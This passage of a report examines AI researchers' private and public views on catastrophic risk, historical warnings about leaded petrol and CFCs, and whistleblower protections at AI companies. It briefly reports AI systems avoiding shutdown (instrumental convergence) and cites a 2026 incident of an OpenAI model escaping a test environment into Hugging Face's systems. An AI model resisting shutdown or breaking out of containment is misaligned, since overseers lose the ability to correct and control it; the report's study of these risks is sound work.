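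Another objection is that researchers have no sound basis for these forecasts. Grace largely agrees. She defends the survey more narrowly, arguing that many people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which gave the public a reason to relax. A survey can disprove that assumption even if every forecast in it is poor.

### Some researchers have not met the arguments

A researcher may say nothing about a danger because she is hiding her alarm, because she has considered the arguments and rejected them, or because she has never come across them. Field looked into the last possibility in a survey published in 2025, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of the 111 who took part, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of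 the basic arguments for thinking that advanced AI could be dangerous. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

The least concerned participants also knew the fewest of these concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people seek them out, and a one-off survey of 111 volunteers isn't enough to tell which. Either way, protecting employees who speak out would not prompt a warning from someone who has never heard the arguments for giving one.

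Other experts know the arguments well and disagree publicly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, the two were incompatible in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about AI and jobs and 26% for AI and human relationships.

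Guests on the two sides mostly disagreed about predictions and causes, and rarely about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, and LeCun's forecasts are enough to explain why he might sound calm.

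That is useful evidence against assuming that every calm expert is secretly frightened. But it comes from people who were willing to discuss their views in public for hours, and they are the least likely to be hiding them. Transcripts also leave out whatever a guest chose not to say, and Koçak and colleagues note that the stated reasoning they analysed may differ from what a speaker thinks in private.

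### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

Slowing down is a more delicate subject for many researchers than extinction, because it concerns their own work. AI Impacts asked respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many respondents who gave extinction a 10% chance therefore can't have wanted a slowdown, or didn't want one enough to say so.

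Opinion may have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A rise from 35% in 2023 would be a large swing, and would fit with the employees' statement in July, but the two figures are comparable only if similar people answered similar questions. Someone who is happy with rapid progress in ordinary AI but wants restraint from a handful of companies could favour "slowing or stopping frontier development" and yet might have chosen "current speed" in 2023. A survey with a low response rate could also over-represent the most worried researchers, particularly if its invitation mentioned risk. The November figure is a reason to repeat the 2023 question. AI Impacts did so in 2024 but had not published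 the results a year later.

### Comparing private and public views

None of these surveys compared researchers' answers with their own public statements. They show that concern about extinction is common among researchers who rarely discuss it publicly, but there are ordinary reasons for this silence. Few people publish their views on subjects outside their own work, and a researcher who estimated a 5% risk with little thought isn't really hiding that view by not mentioning it.

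Survey answers may not be fully candid either. An employee who thinks her company should stop training larger models might hesitate to write that down, even if the researchers promise confidentiality.

Social scientists use a method called a list experiment for questions like this. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country" and "I learned to program before I was 12", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer should slow down its AI development". If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they are.

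To measure how much people hold back, survey designers could ask a third random group to respond to the sensitive statement under their own names. If 10% of that group agreed and the lists implied 30%, about a fifth of AI researchers would be keeping that view to themselves. Timothy Frye and three other political scientists did something similar in Russia in 2015 to test whether Vladimir Putin's popularity was genuine. Nearly nine in ten respondents supported him when asked directly, and the lists implied about eight in ten, so most of his support at the time seems to have been real.

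The method has drawbacks. Someone for whom all five statements are true reveals her view on the sensitive one by answering "five", so researchers have to choose the harmless ones carefully. The method also estimates only how many people in a group are holding back, not which ones. Above all, it needs many respondents, because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,000 respondents in each of the two list groups and a typical spread of answers, the 30% estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Cutting that to three points would take roughly 17,000 people, more than twice as many as the AI Impacts and UCL surveys combined.

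Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team included a list experiment. Even a rough one would be worth running inside the frontier AI companies, where the claims about hidden alarm are strongest. With 500 employees in each list group, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a few employees hiding their views, but it could show whether half the staff privately wanted their employer to slow down.

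## How industrial power shaped two warnings: leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Experts can clearly warn both the public and the people in charge and still change very little. In May 1925 Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, leading American authorities on industrial poisons, told the US Surgeon General that adding lead to petrol would endanger people across the country. Oil companies kept adding lead for half a century. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed to cut production of those gases.

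Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), developed both products. The chemical company DuPont, which owned a third of GM in the 1920s, manufactured them, according to the historian Bill Kovarik in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

### Lead goes into petrol

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it squeezes the petrol and air harder before igniting them. But ordinary petrol in the 1920s burned too abruptly under high pressure and made the engine "knock". In 1921 Midgley's team found that adding about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking. The new fuel went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", with no mention of lead on the label.

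*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes one of the first warnings, a letter of October 1922 in which the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that the lead additive in petrol was "a serious menace to the public health". Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. One of the service's directors advised against investigating because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. In December, the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had done no experiments.

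GM then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to do some research. Under the first contract, in September 1923, the bureau agreed not to issue progress reports to the press. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve manuscripts too. The bureau agreed, which let the company veto what government scientists published about its product.

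In late October 1924, concentrated tetraethyl lead poisoned 40 of the 49 men who worked with it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. They had tremors and hallucinations, and five of them died. At DuPont's plant in the same state, workers called one building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

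The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust from leaded petrol seemed to pose no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, the Harvard physiologist who had investigated the radium dial painters a few months earlier, called the bureau's report "inadequate". Midgley had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning, but about a year later he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to convince them it was safe.

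### The Surgeon General's conference

On 20 May 1925, two weeks after Ethyl suspended sales, the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought the two sides together in Washington. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records what each side knew and how they argued.

Henderson had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets and used it to estimate how much lead people would breathe. If every car burned leaded petrol, someone who spent ten hours a day on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and a garage worker about two and a half milligrams. One authority thought a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson added that hardly any ordinary doctor would recognise a mild case, so a lack of reported cases was weak evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

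Hamilton accepted that a company might control the danger inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She also thought chemists could find another additive. In the First World War, Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish used on fighter planes after it killed 12 workers, even though the country badly needed the planes.

The industry's case had some merit. People feared that oil would run out, and Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further. City health officials had looked for sick workers at filling stations in Ohio and found none. Henderson and Hamilton could support their warnings with calculations and long experience of other lead trades, but they could not identify any member of the public whom exhaust had poisoned.

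Two delegates proposed stopping sales until a committee had studied the hazard. Howard said Ethyl was inclined to agree, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that decision. The delegates settled for praising Ethyl's voluntary suspension and asking Cumming to appoint a publicly funded committee of seven experts.

The committee, which had about seven months, examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, 134 of whom drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded petrol. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. A study of this size could have ruled out a common, severe illness, but not a rare or subtle one. If two years of exposure had made one person in 100 seriously ill, the committee would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding no cases among the 134 men. The same rate across a country of over 100 million people would mean more than a million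 people seriously ill. The committee examined no children, who later turned out to be the most vulnerable.

Its members knew their study was limited. They warned that widespread use might cause chronic illness they had been unable to detect, and urged Congress to pay for further research. According to Rosner and Markowitz, nobody acted on this advice. Ethyl resumed sales in 1926 and paid for the later studies itself.

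Some experts kept their doubts private. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was then also a consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety". In a letter days before the conference, he said he could personally agree with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

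### Robert Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young physician from Cincinnati who advised Ethyl, told the conference that if anyone could show an "actual hazard" to the public, the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once. Until then, he said, people should judge such a valuable product on facts, not opinions. Alan Loeb, who has studied the dispute, calls this the Kehoe rule.

This reasonable-sounding rule allowed Ethyl to keep selling leaded petrol while nobody knew whether it was harmful. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, sets out Loeb's argument that if leaded petrol was harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, Ethyl would profit during the many years critics needed to prove it, while the public breathed the lead. Kehoe also never said how much proof would be enough or who would judge it.

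At the same conference, the Harvard physician Joseph Aub proposed the opposite rule. He calculated that adding lead to all of America's petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it a year, and thought somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous. This rule is also flawed, because nobody can prove that a substance is completely safe. A defender of leaded petrol argued in 1975 that society would suffer immeasurably if it demanded such proof of everything. The committee advised allowing sales, continuing to study people at public expense and being ready to change course. That was a sensible compromise, but only the advice to allow sales was followed.

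Kehoe later directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry had built for him. The industry also paid most of his research costs and all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He wrote afterwards that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. The rule required critics to produce proof, which was almost impossible because hardly anyone outside the industry was paying for research.

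Kehoe's studies also had a flaw that was visible in 1925. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs and compared them with untreated animals, but found the same amount of lead in both because dust from returned cans of the additive had contaminated their quarters. He then tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where leaded petrol had not been sold, and found lead in them too. He came to believe that lead was a normal part of the human body and that people excreted about as much as they took in.

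### Clair Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the problem by accident while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead kept getting into his samples from the air and his chemicals. He built an unusually clean laboratory to keep it out, then began to ask where the lead came from.

Over the years Patterson measured lead in Greenland ice, ancient mummies and deep-water tuna, all less affected by modern pollution than Kehoe's volunteers. In September 1965 he argued in print that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. If everyone in a study has been exposed, comparing them with one another can make a high dose look normal. According to Caltech, Patterson estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors. He also calculated that city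 air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration.

The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that readers could see his faults (Needleman, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*). The following year, Kehoe told a Senate hearing that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive" and saw no danger. Patterson told the same senators that health agencies should not work with the lead industry to decide whether lead was harmful.

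Patterson later said people from Ethyl had visited him and tried to buy his support with research money. After he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body. He said some of Caltech's trustees also tried to have him fired. Needleman's source for all this is a 1992 letter by Patterson, so it gives only Patterson's side, and the timing doesn't prove why he lost the contracts.

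Patterson's exclusion from an official inquiry is easier to establish. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the dangers of lead in the air. The academy left Patterson off the panel, but made Kehoe a consultant and asked a DuPont scientist to write the sections on adult health and lead additives. The panel reported no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels. When the academy reviewed lead again in 1980, it put Patterson on the panel, and he wrote a dissenting chapter because he thought his colleagues were still too cautious.

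Unleaded petrol first came to American filling stations to protect catalytic converters, not because of his evidence. New cars needed converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins them. In January 1973 the EPA ordered that unleaded petrol be generally available by July 1974. Later in 1973 it limited lead in all petrol to protect health.

By then GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, needed people to stop using it. GM and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history*, and a 1970 newspaper report, *Cleaner Air: Unleaded petrol in America*, describes carmakers pressing for unleaded fuel.

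American children's average blood lead level fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Researchers found that lead affected children's mental performance at lower and lower doses. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, as DW reported in *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*.

### Manufactured doubt

Nriagu notes that the tobacco industry perfected a similar defence. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how it worked. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. They set up a research committee, paid scientists to study other possible causes of cancer, and told journalists that the question was still open. A continuing controversy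 was enough to delay regulation, so the companies didn't need to prove that smoking was safe. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway argue that a few of the scientists who had helped the industry later used the same method to dispute acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming.

This describes Ethyl's control of research fairly well, but not everyone who defended leaded petrol. Kehoe seems to have believed what he said, and the committee that cleared the fuel in 1926 consisted of respected outside scientists who stated their doubts openly. Real uncertainty can delay a response even when nobody is manufacturing doubt. To show that a company is manufacturing it, critics need evidence that the company knew more than it admitted, or that it suppressed what others found.

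### The warning about CFCs

GM's laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s as a non-toxic coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's.

CFCs are so stable that nearly all of the gas ever released was still in the air in the early 1970s. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, which turns the ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that oxygen atom in another reaction and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy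 thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation.

Nobody had yet observed any damage. DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory and asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about lead 50 years earlier. DuPont warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs and contributed $8 billion a year to the economy.

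This time, customers acted before there was proof. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and by the end of the decade the federal government had banned most of them. European governments read the same science but rejected the American approach, so European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

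The warning then lost force. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the rules on CFCs to other uses, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that they would destroy 16% of the ozone. But in 1982 and 1983 the academy published new estimates of only 2–4%. The Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes, which would have cost far more than CFCs.

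In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were to blame. But the "hole" alarmed the public more than a gradual decline had. In September 1987, while the cause was still uncertain, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

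### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had publicly backed international limits a year before the treaty. In 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that if CFC production kept growing, ozone would decline significantly in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its level at the time.

Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered to DuPont at least as much as science. CFCs had earned the company little since the aerosol ban. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and would be harder for small rivals to make, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. A treaty could create a market for them. It would also bind European competitors, whereas the stricter American rules that DuPont expected without a treaty would not.

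DuPont still resisted going further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *DU PONT*, a Greenpeace report critical of the company. Eleven days later an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont's managers had decided to stop making CFCs.

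A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. This may be true, but by then the company had been preparing to sell substitutes for two years. It also continued to resist. According to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions, DuPont testified in January 1990 that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In 1991, when they had newer evidence, its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President George H. W. Bush soon moved the American deadline to the end of 1995.

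Some customers moved faster than DuPont had planned. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, so they never needed DuPont's replacement. One of the new coolants, HFC-134a, did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the research | Mostly the industry until the 1960s | Industry, governments and universities |
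| Who had to prove their case | Critics | Critics at first, but the US restricted aerosols before it had proof |
| Substitutes | Available in the 1920s, but dearer | Cheap for aerosols, expensive for refrigeration |
| Visible harm | Poisoned workers in 1924, but no recognised cases among the public | None until the ozone hole in 1985 |
| Economic dependence | Most cars and the oil industry | Several industries, but CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator |
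| What critics lost | Patterson lost two research contracts and was left off an official panel | Poorly documented |

Industry-funded science wasn't always reassuring. Steed and McFarland worked for DuPont and still concluded that CFC production had to be limited, while the independent National Academy of Sciences produced the estimates that weakened the warning in the early 1980s. Kehoe had almost no one to correct him on lead before Patterson, but no company controlled the study of ozone. Universities, government agencies and the World Meteorological Organization were all working on it, so DuPont's scientists could check their results against other people's.

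Substitutes seem to have mattered, but companies influenced how good those substitutes looked. In 1925 Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, told the conference that alcohol also prevented knocking. Kovarik says that industry executives nevertheless claimed there was no alternative to lead. Until DuPont had a plan to sell replacements for CFCs, it insisted that replacing them would be very costly.

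The first restrictions on CFCs came years before anyone saw the ozone hole, whereas even visible harm didn't stop leaded petrol. The deaths in 1924 led several cities to ban it, but they also let Ethyl present lead as a danger to factory workers that better discipline could prevent. Once the plants became safer, the most shocking evidence disappeared while the public's exposure grew.

There is too little evidence to judge whether the treatment of critics made a difference. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 for their work on ozone, but we can't infer from a prize 21 years later how much the dispute harmed them in the meantime. Patterson lost contracts but kept his job and went on working on lead. If his experience frightened other scientists away from the subject, we would have no record of them.

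A seventh difference is the period. In 1925 Cumming had no legal power to ban leaded petrol, even if it proved deadly. By the 1970s the United States had the EPA, the Clean Air Act and a large environmental movement. Two cases can't show which of these seven differences decided the outcome, because any one of them, or any combination, fits equally well.

The period may matter more than anything about the products. The government first restricted leaded petrol and CFC aerosols within a few years of each other in the 1970s. The lead warning took half a century and the CFC warning took 13 years partly because the first began in 1922 and the second in 1974. These figures also depend on what counts as success. If Ethyl's suspension of sales counts, Clark's warning succeeded in less than three years, although it later failed.

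Both warnings made much more progress once a powerful company had a reason to want change. GM needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters, and DuPont hoped to sell substitutes for CFCs. But in each case the company's interests changed while the scientific evidence grew stronger and regulators were threatening to act. Nobody can know what DuPont would have done in 1986 if CFCs had been highly profitable, or if there had been no ozone hole.

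### What history can and can't teach about AI

People who write about AI policy compare AI with nuclear technology more often than with petrol or refrigerators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the nuclear comparison. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon is a specific device made from rare materials, whereas AI is mostly software with thousands of uses, and private companies rather than governments lead its development.

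Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how rivals might behave. It can also show what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities, because the plan seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI treaty that favoured one country might fail for the same reason. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to consider because governments seriously discussed such a plan.

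The histories of leaded petrol and CFCs suggest questions to ask when an AI company says that its product is safe: who paid for the tests, whether the company could block publication, and whether anyone outside it can repeat them. They also show that a promise to stop when someone proves harm is weak, though it means much more if the company says beforehand what evidence would count and lets someone else judge it. Hatz describes a stricter approach from nuclear safety, in which developers must show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Aub wanted in 1925, but requires an acceptable level of risk instead of perfect safety.

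None of this shows whether warnings about AI are true. Like the *Late lessons* cases, lead and ozone are well known partly because the warnings were correct. If AI companies behave as Ethyl did, that is a reason to distrust their reassurances, but it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

The analogy with AI is weakest for warnings of human extinction. Patterson could measure lead in ice and compare it with lead in people. Lead levels in children's blood fell after countries phased out leaded petrol, and the ozone layer began to recover after they gave up CFCs. Both harms were slow, measurable and at least partly reversible. An AI that escaped human control might leave no time to collect evidence and no way to undo the damage. Acting before there is proof would be more valuable in that case, but it would also be harder to tell a true warning from a false one.

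Hatz adds that there is no record of what would have happened otherwise, and that a single case is a poor basis for a general rule. People can also choose whichever case suits them. Someone who starts from leaded petrol will expect companies to fight every warning, but one who starts from 1974, when biologists voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA experiments, will have more faith in researchers' restraint.

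## What it costs to warn about AI

Clair Patterson lost two research contracts after he challenged the lead industry, though the timing doesn't prove why. The harm people suffer for warning about AI is just as hard to establish. An employee may lose her job or her shares, a campaigner may receive a subpoena, and a company may stop returning an adviser's calls. Any of these is retaliation only if someone did it because the person spoke out, and the company involved usually gives a different reason.

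### OpenAI's departure agreements

AI companies often pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests over time. Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave. But in May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an unusually restrictive agreement. According to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

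Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger whistleblower laws.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he was embarrassed by it and had not known. On 23 May the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the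 money he had risked.

Whether Altman knew is still disputed. Gizmodo described leaked documents, signed by him and other executives, that made former employees' equity depend on their behaviour, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2025).

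A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If an employee with $2 million of vested equity thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer will cancel it, speaking out costs her $200,000 on average, before legal fees. The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from knowing that OpenAI had made silence a condition of keeping the equity, so when few former employees criticised the company, outsiders could reasonably have taken this as a good sign.

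AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as their code and the weaknesses in their security. But a ban on criticism also covers a former employee's opinion of a product that anyone can use.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. Kokotajlo helped organise the letter. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

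The letter contained little about what the signatories had seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

Platformer suggested the signatories' contracts might have stopped them from saying more. They may also have had no scandal to reveal. Someone can believe a company is moving too fast towards a dangerous technology without having seen it do anything improper, and much of the concern about advanced AI is of this kind. The letter was stronger evidence that employees felt unable to speak than that OpenAI had hidden a particular danger.

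### Why whistleblower law misses lawful dangers

The signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. Such a law would not have protected a chemist at Ethyl in 1925 who told the government that exhaust fumes would poison the public, because selling leaded petrol was legal in most of the United States.

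Legislators had reasons for drawing the line there. A court can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether its plans were dangerous. An employer also needs to be able to overrule, and sometimes dismiss, an employee who thinks every product is unsafe. But rules for a new technology are written after it appears, so the people who first understand its risks have the least protection.

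American law protects only some of the people who warn about dangerous technology. Sayidali and her co-authors explain that a federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but not employees of private companies. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception. The paper gives the example of a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had seen this coming and told the government, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing her.

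Three newer measures try to close the gap. The table shows how they stood in early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection from retaliation since August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who can report | All employees for lawbreaking, but only certain safety staff for lawful dangers | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Current and former employees and contractors |
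| What they can report | Lawbreaking and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law and "substantial and specific" dangers |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities or managers | The European AI Office | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress or managers |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first of these to protect some AI employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". According to FindLaw, the law defines this as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear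 weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This leaves out many dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large it is. Nor does a model that threatens hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A danger like leaded petrol, which harmed people slowly and separately, would fail the single-incident test even if it affected the whole country.

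An employee also has to work out whether the law protects her. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risk only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

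SB 53 is stronger on proof, and retaliation cases often fail for lack of it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and her colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages the executive's former coworkers from speaking up.

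Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, an employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same if she had said nothing. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. But these provisions would probably not have covered a complaint about child safety unless the executive had reported a breach of the law.

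LawAI notes that California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The greater deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can win damages. It is also unclear what a successful report would achieve, because the state attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

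SB 53 does more for employees who report false statements. Large AI companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and may not mislead the public about them. Any employee can therefore tell the attorney general that her company has broken its own published safety rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. How well this works depends on choices that California was still making in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

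### The European channel and the federal bill

The European Commission opened a reporting channel for breaches of the EU's AI Act in late November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. But for the first eight months, people who reported a breach had legal protection only if its subject, such as product safety, already fell under an older EU directive. Protection for AI Act reports in general began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Kinstellar.

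The EU's approach covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. A developer that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it. The AI Office began enforcing this obligation on the same day in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A researcher in San Francisco could also use the channel, though European law would probably do little to help her if her employer fired her.

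The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would go further than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to a committee. It would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, without requiring 50 casualties. An employee who won her case could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

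In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps. An employee would have to show that her company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill also doesn't clearly cover unvested equity, which could matter more than salary to senior staff, or specifically bar retaliation through an employee's visa or immigration status.

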